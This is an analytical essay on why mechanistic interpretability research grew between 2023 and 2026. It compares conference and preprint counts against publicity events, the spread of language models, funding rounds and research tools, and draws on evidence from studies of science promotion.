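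Mechanistic interpretability was also outgrowing explainable AI before the publicity. *Unboxing the Black Box* gives 934, 1,274 and 1,963 Web of Science records for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the same database, the growth factor for mechanistic interpretability was 2.2 times that for explainable AI from 2022 to 2023 and 1.7 times from 2023 to 2024. Mechanistic interpretability had only 3 records in 2022, too few to conclude that its lead was narrowing. But the figures give no reason to think that the two fields were growing at the same rate until October 2023.

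Interest in the wider area was also rising. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) tracks the 20 most common keywords at ICLR, and "interpretability" entered the list in 2024, for papers submitted by September 2023. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that the number of publications in Scopus combining "machine learning" with "interpretable" has risen markedly since about 2018 and reached 8,097 in 2025.

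### AI safety as a whole

Many people come to mechanistic interpretability because they worry about advanced AI, and that worry could have increased every kind of safety research. In the public dataset of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers classified by a language model, AI safety made up 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The 2026 share, which does not yet include NeurIPS, was 8.3%.

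The number of AI safety papers rose 7.4-fold, from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025. Mechanistic interpretability papers at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences rose only slightly more over the same period, 7.7-fold, so whatever drove their growth may have had little to do with interpretability in particular. However, safety papers grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and doubled in 2025, while mechanistic interpretability papers doubled in 2024 and grew 3.7-fold in 2025.

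AI safety as a whole is an imperfect comparison because the dataset's safety papers include interpretability papers. Publicity about interpretability could also have led people into other safety research. A better comparison would use subjects other than interpretability, such as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, at conferences whose deadlines had all passed before the publicity began.

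Research on the social effects of AI grew far less than safety research. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts papers on responsible AI, a broad heading that includes bias and fairness, at leading AI conferences. The count rose 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences grew by 19%. A general increase in concern about AI therefore can't explain why safety papers more than tripled that year.

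### Whether language models explain the growth

Khanbayov and Kurban attribute demand for mechanistic interpretability to the spread of language models into settings such as medicine, law and national security. If they are right, the field could have grown without publicity. They don't test this explanation, but some of its consequences can be checked. They expect the field's growth to be flatter and last longer than in most fast-growing topics, and think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

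From 2023 to 2024, mechanistic interpretability grew at nearly the same rate as the number of people studying language models. In 2025 it had about twice as many papers as it would have had if it had grown only in proportion to that number. Growth in language model research therefore accounts for roughly half of the field's papers that year, and the other half needs another explanation.

A delay between language-model research and interpretability research doesn't obviously explain the growth. The keyword count of language-model papers grew at least 2.8-fold from 2022 to 2023. If interpretability research followed a year later, mechanistic interpretability should have grown about as much from 2023 to 2024, but it only doubled. A two-year delay would fit the 3.7-fold growth of 2025 better, but with only three yearly counts for the field, an analyst who can choose the delay can make almost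 any explanation fit.

The pressure to understand models is also not necessarily proportional to the number of papers about them. A single model used by hundreds of millions of people might create more pressure than a thousand papers on small models. This makes it more plausible that the pressure caused the growth in interpretability research, but it also makes that explanation harder to disprove, since any growth rate would be compatible with it.

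Differences between conferences give some support to the language-model explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues ran the same survey on the 2025 editions of ACL, which specializes in language, and CVPR, which specializes in images. About 27% of the explainability papers at ACL, where language models dominate, were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 8% at CVPR. The samples were small (108 papers from ACL and 79 from CVPR), and a single year can't show where the field was growing faster.

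Within the two larger conferences, a move toward language applications can't account for most of the increase in the mechanistic share. At NeurIPS, the share of explainability papers with applications to language tasks stayed at 23% between 2023 and 2024, while the mechanistic share rose from 18% to 23%. At ICLR, the language share rose only from 32% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, while the mechanistic share rose from 20% to 30%. Both shares rose steeply only at ICML. However, the survey question is a weak measure of what a paper studies, because a paper that works out the computations inside a language model may have no application to report.

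A more direct test would divide mechanistic interpretability papers by the kind of network they examine. Papers on image or protein models carry the same label and could benefit from the same publicity, but the spread of chatbots gives researchers less of a direct reason to write them. If those papers had multiplied as fast as papers on language models, the language-model explanation would be doubtful. If their number had grown no faster than the conferences, publicity for the field as a whole would look like a weak cause.

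## Dating the publicity and checking whether growth followed it

Publicity can only have caused research that began after it. Publicity moments, conference deadlines and preprints all have dates, so an analyst can identify papers that came too early to be a response to a given moment. This check is better at ruling effects out than at confirming them, because new methods, grants and software often appeared in the same weeks as the press coverage.

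### The main publicity moments

On October 4, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described using a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer language model. Anthropic announced the paper the next day (Anthropic, 2023). The early audience was mostly technical. On October 8, the software developer Simon Willison told readers of his blog that Anthropic appeared to have made a major breakthrough (*Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, 2023). By the next day, readers of the technology news site Slashdot were arguing about the paper under the same headline (Slashdot, 2023).

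Anthropic reached a wider public in May 2024. On May 21, it announced *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were already using. On May 23, it released a version of the model in which researchers had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If a user asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* says the demonstration was online for 24 hours, and TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* reproduces the company's May 23 post. On May 24, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) covered the research for general readers and quoted the announcement's claim that this was the first detailed look inside a modern commercial model.

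On March 26, 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler probes at recognizing harmful requests, and said it would give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The next day, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) announced papers on circuits inside Claude. One circuit linked "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin" when the model had to name a state capital.

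On April 24, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that was partly a recruitment appeal. He called it an ideal time to join the field, suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider doing so, and mentioned open jobs on Anthropic's team. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

On January 12, 2026, MIT Technology Review included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. Its press release (MIT Technology Review, 2026) named only five of the ten, including next-generation nuclear power and AI companions but not mechanistic interpretability. News outlets that worked from the release would not have learned that the field was on the list.

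| Date | Publicity moment | Main audience | New technical result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 4–5, 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Researchers and programmers | Yes |
| May 21, 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Researchers and the general press | Yes |
| May 23, 2024 | Golden Gate Claude | The public | No, a demonstration of the May 21 result |
| March 26, 2025 | Google DeepMind's negative results | Interpretability researchers | Yes, unfavorable |
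| March 27, 2025 | Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers | Researchers and programmers | Yes |
| April 24, 2025 | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Scientists, companies and governments | No |
| January 12, 2026 | MIT Technology Review's list | General and business readers | No |

All the favorable publicity on these dates except the magazine's list came from Anthropic or its chief executive. A test using these dates would therefore largely measure the effect of one company's announcements, which often came with research results or job offers.

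The unfavorable publicity also lasted longer than a single post. Introducing an interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin said Neel Nanda had given up hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview on a widely read blog, describes 2024 and 2025 as years of disappointment. Teams that mapped the same model's features got different results, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. The number of main-track papers still rose fastest in 2025, although this publicity should have slowed growth if publicity drives it. But papers take time to appear, so many from 2025 may reflect the mood of 2024.

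### Measuring the attention

Search interest, Wikipedia page views and news volume are the usual measures of public attention, but all three are hard to use for a subject this small. Google Trends reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a score of 100 for "mechanistic interpretability" on its own chart could mean far fewer searches than a score of 5 for "ChatGPT" on another. Putting both terms on one chart makes their scores comparable, but the smaller term may then round to zero.

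Wikipedia publishes daily views for each article, but only from the day the article was created. If editors created an article because of the publicity, there are no earlier views to use as a baseline. A news search for the field's name misses stories that describe the work only as mapping a model's "mind", and a search for "Anthropic" also returns stories about everything else the company does.

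Votes on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, are a narrower measure, but they can be compared across posts because roughly the same readers vote on all of them. Plushcap, a site that tracks companies' blog posts, lists 169 points for Golden Gate Claude. The launch of the Claude 3 models in March 2024 got 1,016 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 665 in June. The announcement that Claude was available in Europe got 145.

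The field's most famous demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, drew about a sixth as many votes as a major product launch and only slightly more than a routine one. New models also give people a reason to study how models work, so a rise in research after May 2024 could be a delayed response to Claude 3 as easily as to Golden Gate Claude.

### Which papers came too early

Most of the publicity came too late to explain the rise in AI safety's share of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. ICLR's deadline for 2024 was September 28, 2023, a week before *Towards Monosemanticity*. ICML's was February 1, 2024, and NeurIPS's was May 22, one day after *Scaling Monosemanticity* and one day before Golden Gate Claude. A day is too short to plan, run and write up a study, so none of the research in the 370 safety papers accepted in 2024 could have been a response to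 the events of that May.

*Towards Monosemanticity* could have prompted some of the ICML and NeurIPS papers, but none at ICLR, which accepted about 2,260 of the 8,905 papers. If safety's share at ICLR had stayed at 1.5%, ICLR would have had 34 safety papers, and the other two conferences would have needed 336, or 5.1% of their papers, to make up the total. The dataset's creators describe the three conferences' shares as similar, which doesn't fit a gap that large, so much of the jump had probably happened by September 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for ten months. The dataset's website gives figures for each conference, so this is easy to check.

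Submission deadlines limit when authors did the research, but authors can revise the title and abstract after acceptance, and the model that classified the papers read only those. For ICML 2026, the dataset's builders could not find the full text of 45 safety papers because the titles had changed so much between submission and publication. An author could therefore have submitted a paper on "sparse representations" in September 2023 and published it as mechanistic interpretability the following spring.

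Safety is also a much wider subject than mechanistic interpretability. The survey of explainability papers by Moshkovitz and colleagues allows a narrower test. Dividing its counts by the number of papers each conference accepted, and putting the conferences in order of deadline instead of year, gives this series:

| Conference | Deadline | Latest publicity moments before it | Mechanistic papers | Per 10,000 accepted |
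|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | January 26, 2023 | None | 3 | 16 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | May 17, 2023 | None | 20 | 62 |
| ICLR 2024 | September 28, 2023 | None | 18 | 80 |
| ICML 2024 | February 1, 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, 4 months earlier | 14 | 54 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | May 22, 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, 7.5 months earlier | 29 | 72 |
| ICLR 2025 | October 1, 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude, 4 months earlier | 49 | 132 |

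The field's share of papers barely changed at the two conferences whose deadlines fell between October 2023 and the end of May 2024. Together they had 65 mechanistic papers per 10,000, compared with 56 at the three earlier conferences, a ratio of 1.2 (95% range 0.8 to 1.8). There is therefore no sign of a quick response to *Towards Monosemanticity*, though a moderate one would be consistent with the range.

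The clear rise came at ICLR 2025, where the share was 2.2 times the average for the previous five conferences (range 1.5 to 3.1). That timing would fit both researchers who changed topic after Golden Gate Claude and newcomers attracted by the 2023 paper a year earlier. However, ICLR already had the highest share before the publicity. Its 2025 share was only 1.7 times its 2024 share (range 1.0 to 2.9), so the evidence for a break is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

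Newcomers take even longer to show up in these counts. Someone who became curious in May 2024 could have applied to MATS that September, joined the program in early 2025, submitted a paper by the NeurIPS deadline of May 15, 2025, and presented it in December. Even this quick route takes more than 18 months from the demonstration to the conference. Main-track papers nearly quadrupled in 2025, which is about when work by newcomers drawn in during 2023 and 2024 would be expected to appear. Very little of that growth can be due to the circuit-tracing papers or Amodei's essay, which appeared only seven and three weeks, respectively, before the NeurIPS deadline, the last of the year at the three conferences.

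### Testing for a break in the trend

An interrupted time series is a statistical test for whether a trend changed at a known date. The analyst fits the trend before the event, extends it forward, and asks whether the later figures depart from it. For counts that grow by a percentage, a common version is

log *Y*ₜ = *a* + *b t* + *c D*ₜ + *d* (*t* − *T*) *D*ₜ + error

where *Y*ₜ is the number of papers in period *t* and *T* is the date when an effect should begin, meaning the publicity moment plus a plausible delay. *D*ₜ is 0 before *T* and 1 afterward. The prior trend is *b*. A sudden jump in the number of papers appears as *c*, and a lasting change in the growth rate as *d*.

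If publicity prompted a burst of papers from people who were ready to write them, *c* would be positive and *d* close to zero. If it brought in students who went on to recruit other students, *d* would be positive. This equation doesn't describe a burst that fades, so an analyst who expects one has to add a term for it.

The series of yearly preprint counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is too short to settle much. A line fitted to the logarithms of the four counts from 2020 to 2023 implies growth of 50% a year and predicts 193 preprints in 2024 and 290 in 2025. The actual counts were 257 and 657, or 33% and 127% higher.

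Both actual counts fall inside the 95% prediction range, which is about 60 to 580 preprints for 2024 and 80 to 1,100 for 2025, so the apparently large effect is within the uncertainty of the prediction. The range is wide because fitting a line to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter around it. The prediction also depends on where the series starts. Without 2020, when most of the matching preprints were probably about probing, the prediction for 2025 falls from 290 to 216.

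The yearly count for 2023 includes almost three months of preprints posted after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so it is not a clear baseline for the period before the publicity. The 2024 count is a single total for the whole year, so it can't show whether growth picked up before or after Golden Gate Claude.

Monthly preprint counts would be much better than yearly ones. Because arXiv records the day each paper first appeared, the search behind the yearly series could also produce monthly counts, giving 45 months of data between January 2020 and the first publicity moment. At about ten preprints a month, chance alone would often move a monthly count by three in either direction, but adding months together reduces this noise relative to the total.

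If publicity raised monthly output by half, on top of the 50% yearly trend, the counts might be 120 in the year before and 270 in the year after, a ratio of 2.25 with a 95% range of 1.8 to 2.8. The trend alone would produce a ratio of 1.5, which is outside that range, so the test would detect the effect. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out only seven and a half months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, so their effects cannot be observed separately for a full year. The circuit papers and Amodei's essay were only four weeks apart, and no monthly series could separate their effects.

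The conference calendar also creates false breaks. Authors often post preprints soon after submitting them to a conference, so preprints in most areas of machine learning cluster around deadlines. Golden Gate Claude appeared the day after the NeurIPS deadline, so preprints would probably have surged in the following weeks without it. Comparing June 2024 with June 2023, or with the same month in topics that had no publicity, would remove most of this pattern.

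The analyst should also choose the delay before looking at the counts. Testing five moments with three delays each makes 15 tests. If the tests were independent and no break existed, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would find a break at the usual 5% threshold. It is also useful to repeat the analysis for dates without notable publicity, because if an arbitrary date in 2022 shows as large a break as May 2024 does, the method is finding noise.

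### Separating a result from its publicity

*Towards Monosemanticity* gave researchers a new method and also publicized the field, and either could explain a rise in research after it. A useful new method should increase the number of papers that use it, while publicity should also increase work in the field that is unrelated to the method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 40 papers using sparse autoencoders and 60 other mechanistic papers before the announcement. If there were 120 sparse autoencoder papers and 66 others two years later, the method would be the better explanation for the growth. If there were 80 and 120, both groups would have doubled, and publicity or another cause affecting the whole field would be more likely. Counting preprints by month and technique would show which pattern occurred.

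This comparison can understate the effect of publicity. Newcomers tend to start with the method that made them curious, so people attracted by Golden Gate Claude would mostly write papers about sparse autoencoders. Established researchers might also switch to sparse autoencoders from other techniques, which would hold down the number of papers on those techniques even as the field gained people. To reduce both problems, an analyst could count first-time authors separately, whatever technique they used, and check whether established authors were publishing more papers in total or had only changed techniques.

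Amodei writes that Anthropic discovered the use of sparse autoencoders for this purpose in parallel with others. Cunningham and colleagues posted a preprint on the same technique on September 15, 2023, almost three weeks before the publicity. If nearly all the later papers built on Anthropic's version, that might reflect the company's visibility, but it might also be because Anthropic's study was longer and more detailed.

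Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders provide a test in the other direction, because they gave researchers a reason to stop using the method without making the field less visible. If technical results guide researchers, papers on sparse autoencoders should have become less common from late 2025 while other mechanistic papers kept increasing in number. But Anthropic's circuit papers came out the next day and gave researchers an alternative, so a decline would not show which of the two events caused it.

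The best tests are publicity events that didn't introduce a new method. Amodei's essay is one, but it discussed the circuit results at length and announced that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, so the effect of the publicity is hard to separate from that of the money. The magazine's list of January 2026 is a better test. An effect on applications should have appeared within months, and an effect on papers could have shown up in submissions to the workshop with a May 8 deadline. By then, though, AI-written papers were inflating submissions, and the list may only have recognized growth that had already happened.

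Occasionally a result gets clearly more publicity than specialists think it deserves. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced that most neurons in large language models have one main job and are much easier to read than the field had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* collected the reactions. OpenAI staff called the announcement potentially historic, while one observer noted that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were saying the work was fine. Mowshowitz judged it a solid contribution and some of the excitement excessive. Growth after an announcement like this, particularly among people new to the subject, would be better evidence that publicity caused the growth than growth after a result that specialists also admired.

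### What happened in other sciences

Other sciences have measured the effect of publicity with better designs. In the study of the *New York Times* strike, *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the newspaper covered in 1979 received significantly more citations in each of the next ten years, according to UCSD. David Phillips, who led the study, suggested that the newspaper acted as a filter for doctors and scientists, who face more research than they can read, by sending some of them to articles they would have missed.

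The strike comparison rests on few articles, because the strike lasted only about three months and the newspaper could have picked out only a limited number from one journal in that time. UCSD's announcement gives no citation figures for that period. With so few articles, failing to find a difference doesn't prove there was none, so the editors' judgment may still explain part of the 73% gap.

Randomized trials avoid the problem of editors choosing better articles to promote. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran one of the most careful such trials, reported in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven scientists with large followings each adopted a journal in their field. Every month the coordinator drew five recent articles at random from each journal, and the scientist tweeted about one in their usual style and ignored the other four. Ten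 rounds per journal produced 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls.

In the five journals with download figures, readers downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither difference was statistically significant.

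Other trials, several of which Branch and colleagues review, give mixed results:

| Articles | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 130 in public health | The journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | None detected after two years |
| 694 in cardiology | Twitter, with 24 hours of free access | 12% more, but not significant in a reanalysis |
| 48 on headache | A campaign with press releases, social media and more | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
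| 177 in neurosurgery | One post from the journal's account | None detected after two years |
| 162 in cardiology | Twitter | None detected after about a year |

In the neurosurgery trial, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (Vieli, Battilana and colleagues, 2024), promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations after two years and the others 7.09. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 4.7 fewer citations to 1.2 more, so a gain of more than 17% is unlikely. Vieli and colleagues had earlier seen more downloads for promoted articles when editors chose which ones to promote, but the advantage disappeared when the choice was random. They suggest that promoting especially interesting work may still help. In the last trial in the table, *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, promotion raised the median online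 attention score from 1 to 4 but did not increase the number of people who saved the articles to a reference manager.

Another trial used 13 accounts with almost 53,000 followers in total. It reported that tweeted articles gained an average of 3.1 citations in a year, compared with 0.7 for control articles. Outside researchers reanalyzed the trial and found no benefit, but the original team stands by its result.

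These trials suggest that ordinary promotion has a small effect at most, but they tested very small amounts of publicity. The average tweet in the experiment by Branch and colleagues had 2,973 views and sent 18 people to the article. By contrast, Golden Gate Claude was open for a day to anyone who visited Anthropic's website, and the press covered the research behind it.

The trials also can't detect growth in a whole topic, because they compare articles from the same journal. Suppose a tweet about one shark study led a student to study sharks and cite several of the journal's shark articles. The promoted article and its controls would both gain citations, and the trial would show no difference.

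Prizes are a closer comparison because they draw attention to a topic for years. Jin and colleagues found that ten years after a prize, prizewinning topics had 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's most cited scientists than matched topics. These gains built up slowly. After five years they were between 17% and 30%, depending on the measure.

The largest gain, 55%, was in the number of scientists who kept publishing on the topic. Publicity may therefore work partly by persuading people to stay, which a count of newcomers would miss. If publicity did the same for mechanistic interpretability, it would have mattered most during the disappointments of 2024 and 2025.

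Like the 40% gain in papers, effects of this size would explain little of mechanistic interpretability's growth. However, a young field with a few dozen papers can grow by percentages that are impossible for an established topic.

Attention can also shift effort between topics instead of adding to it. *The missing Nobels*, a November 2026 review of research on prizes, reports that after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder, appointed a scientist as an investigator, related papers by scientists who were not appointed lost citations compared with similar papers. Publicity for mechanistic interpretability could similarly have drawn attention away from neighboring topics.

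### Whether citations can stand in for new researchers

Most of this evidence concerns citations, because databases record them automatically, but a publicized paper could collect hundreds of citations without adding anyone to the field. Mosbach and colleagues found that most citations to papers in the interpretability track at the two main language conferences came from papers on other subjects. In their survey, 60% of the researchers who didn't work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas.

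Citations and new entrants can still rise together for whole topics. In the study of prizes, citations rose by 33% and new entrants by 37%. But these are averages over many topics, and the citation figure is based on yearly citations to all work on a topic, whereas the Twitter trials followed individual articles. An article could fail to gain citations while its topic gained researchers, or the reverse.

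A more useful measure would count only citations from an author's first paper in mechanistic interpretability. If a high share of those papers cited *Scaling Monosemanticity*, it at least reached many newcomers. That would not show that it drew them to the field, because anyone who entered for another reason would soon have had to read it. Citations from newcomers outside machine learning, such as the neuroscientists whom Amodei addressed, would be more informative, because these newcomers are less likely to have come across the paper in their ordinary work.

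### What researchers themselves report

Newcomers' own accounts of why they entered the field would be the most direct evidence, but there are very few. Mor Geva, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who studies how language models work, told Scientific American that explainable AI had grown rapidly, "especially since LLMs have started to emerge". This supports the idea that language models contributed to the growth, but it is one researcher's impression of a field wider than mechanistic interpretability, not an account of why someone entered it.

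People who know a field well may also join or leave it depending on whether they think it can succeed. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata left interpretability pessimistic about its prospects and later returned to it at Goodfire. Publicity would matter to such people mainly if it changed their view of the field's prospects.

Mosbach and colleagues asked 138 people why interpretability was important, not why anyone joined the field. The most common reasons were understanding what models can and can't do (90%), explaining models to users (66%) and making them more trustworthy (59%). The survey was open from March 19 to June 7, 2024, so the May 21 announcement fell about four-fifths of the way through. If the responses are dated and enough arrived after the announcement, someone could check whether attitudes changed, although early and late respondents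 may differ for other reasons.

A survey of people already in the field could ask what they had just read or seen when they first considered joining, and what they would have done otherwise. It should let them answer freely before showing them a list of famous papers, since almost everyone in the field now knows about Golden Gate Claude and may give it credit in hindsight. Dated records would help check their memories. If someone says they joined because of Golden Gate Claude, which was released in May 2024, but they had signed up for an interpretability course that February, the course record is the better evidence.

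## Weighing funding and research tools as causes

Grants and free software can make a field grow even without publicity. Mechanistic interpretability gained both in the same years that it gained publicity, so they may have caused some of the growth that people credit to publicity. Comparing the dates of grants and research settles part of the question, since a grant can only pay for research done after it arrives.

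### When the money arrived

Some philanthropic money came well before the publicity. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals on AI alignment in October 2021. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists interpretability as one of the call's four research directions. Chris Olah wrote the description of that direction, according to Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call. Open Philanthropy later recommended $15,700,072 in grants across the program and named five recipients for interpretability, including David Bau.

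Professors typically spend such grants on students over several years, so these would have raised output gradually, without a jump after October 2023.

The larger sums came later:

| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 16, 2024 | Goodfire's seed round | $7 million |
| April 15, 2025 (applications closed) | Open Philanthropy's call on technical AI safety | About $40 million across 21 research areas |
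| April 18, 2025 | Goodfire's Series A round | $50 million |
| February 5, 2026 | Goodfire's Series B round | $150 million |
| May 26, 2026 (applications closed) | Schmidt Sciences' interpretability program | $300,000 to $1 million per project |

Most of this money came too late to explain the rise from 27 main-track papers in 2024 to 100 in 2025. The last deadline for the 2025 papers was a month after Open Philanthropy's call closed. Open Philanthropy promised in its *Request for Proposals* to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal, so few of the projects it funded could have produced a paper by that deadline. The money could have contributed to the 801 workshop submissions of May 2026.

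Only part of the $40 million was for interpretability. Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", and some of those, such as training small models to reason in plain language, are not mechanistic interpretability. The funder also sought alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach to finding features. In this case it was responding to research that had already grown, and was trying to change its direction.

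The amount of research that Goodfire's funding rounds paid for is harder to estimate, because nobody outside the company knows how much of the money went into publishable research. Goodfire announced its $7 million seed round in a press release, and Founder Lodge's *Goodfire*, a company listing, gives the date. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that the second round would pay for research and for Ember, a platform the company was developing with customers. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) covered the third round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The three rounds raised $207 million, but only the first $7 million arrived before April 2025.

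Smaller grants can affect several indicators at once. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a grant of $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger. The money covered research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship program, so it could have increased both the number of papers and the number of newcomers.

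Giving to AI safety as a whole also rose quickly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the funder Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. It is hard to tell from totals like this how much went to interpretability, because funders rarely break them down by subject.

The biggest gap in the record is what companies spend on their own teams. Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of the field's best-known researchers and don't publish their budgets. If a company doubles its interpretability team, the change won't appear in any grant database, and an analyst could easily mistake the resulting papers for an effect of publicity.

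### How many papers acknowledge a funder

Researchers can use the public dataset of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers to check how much of the growth came from funded organizations. Its builders searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organizations, mentorship programs and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers (26%) had a link to at least one of these.

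Many of those links are to employers, not donors. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy was the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, with 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, was credited in 10 papers and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

The share of papers with a detected link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, so the combined total for 2019 to 2025 gives a better comparison. If about 450 of the 600 linked papers date from those years, they made up 34% of the papers in that period, compared with 16% in 2026. Papers without a detected link increased from 4 in 2019 to 804 in 2026, which is 85% of the total increase.

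The dataset's builders concluded that most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. Missed links are unlikely to overturn this conclusion. The builders estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the number of linked papers in 2026 from 150 to about 167. Linked papers would make up at least half of the 2026 total only if the search had missed more than two thirds of the real links. It could have missed more in later years if nobody added new funders to the list, but probably not that many more.

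A bigger problem is that money can affect a paper that never mentions it. A MATS fellow may thank MATS but not the donors who paid for the program. A graduate student on a university salary may use free software that a safety grant paid for, or may have learned the subject from a funded course. The search therefore shows that most authors did not work for these organizations or credit them, but it can't show that the same papers would exist without the organizations' spending.

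The dataset also includes hundreds of papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which computer security researchers would study even without safety funding, so interpretability papers could have a much higher linked share than average.

There is a limit to how high the share of interpretability papers with a detected link could be. If interpretability made up 28% of the searchable papers in 2026, as it did across all years, there were about 267 interpretability papers that year. Even if all 150 linked papers were about interpretability, 117 of the 267, or 44%, would have no detected link. The real share without a link is presumably higher, because some linked papers must concern other subjects. The builders have released their results for each paper, so anyone could replace this estimate with a count.

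Publicity would produce growth outside the funded organizations, since it reaches people whom grants don't. The spread of language models would produce the same pattern, because university researchers can take up a new subject with the salaries and equipment they already have. The acknowledgments make safety philanthropy less likely as the main direct cause, but they aren't evidence for publicity over the spread of language models.

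### Money, status and the label

Funding can also change what researchers call their work. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the older community of language-processing researchers embraced the word "mechanistic" partly because it had become associated with students, money and social life. Professors need students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities associated with effective altruism had granted millions of dollars for it. Student societies at many elite universities discussed it over free meals.

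Suppose a professor has studied the internals of language models for years under another name. Calling this work mechanistic interpretability takes no effort and may attract better applicants and a new source of grants. In the first year, only the label changes. If the lab then takes on two more students, who write papers that nobody would otherwise have written, the relabeling has led to real growth. Counting the people in the lab could distinguish this growth from the initial relabeling, which counting papers can't do.

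Saphra and Wiegreffe support the argument with public posts, examples and their own knowledge of the community. They do not count researchers who changed their label after receiving a grant. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, give a less pointed account, in which scattered research communities converged on the term as interest in networks' internal mechanisms grew. Both accounts imply that the label spread faster than the research, but they differ over whether money was a main reason.

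Status is also hard to separate from publicity. Students may have been excited about the field because they had seen Golden Gate Claude. If so, a professor who adopted the label to recruit them was responding indirectly to publicity. But Olah's description in the 2021 call had already given university researchers a financial reason to describe their work in terms the field would recognize.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call used a star to mark its favorite topics, including practical applications of interpretability, and a dagger to mark topics it discouraged, including new model designs that would be easier to understand. These markings make it possible to test whether funding influences what researchers study. If it does, papers on practical applications should have increased relative to papers on the discouraged designs from about 2026, especially among applicants. The test would need a comparison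 with researchers who had no interest in the grants, because Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders also gave everyone a reason to look for practical uses.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also expected that if the AI safety community lost interest in the field, some generous funding would disappear and many researchers would leave, while others would carry on out of curiosity. If funding fell while press attention continued, the result would be better evidence about the role of money than anything from the years of growth, when money and attention increased together.

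### What the tools made cheaper

Research on a model's internals requires access to its parameters, the numbers learned during training. Researchers outside AI companies therefore depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also need software to read and change what happens inside the model, and five projects made different parts of that work easier.

| Tool | First available | What it made cheaper |
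|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | August 2022 | Reading and changing a language model's internal values |
| Neuronpedia | Summer 2023, rebuilt in early 2024 | Looking up neurons and features in a web browser |
| nnsight | About October 2023 | Running the same experiments on models too large for a researcher's own computers |
| SAELens | Spring 2024 | Training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that others had trained |
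| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Getting a full set of trained autoencoders for a modern model |

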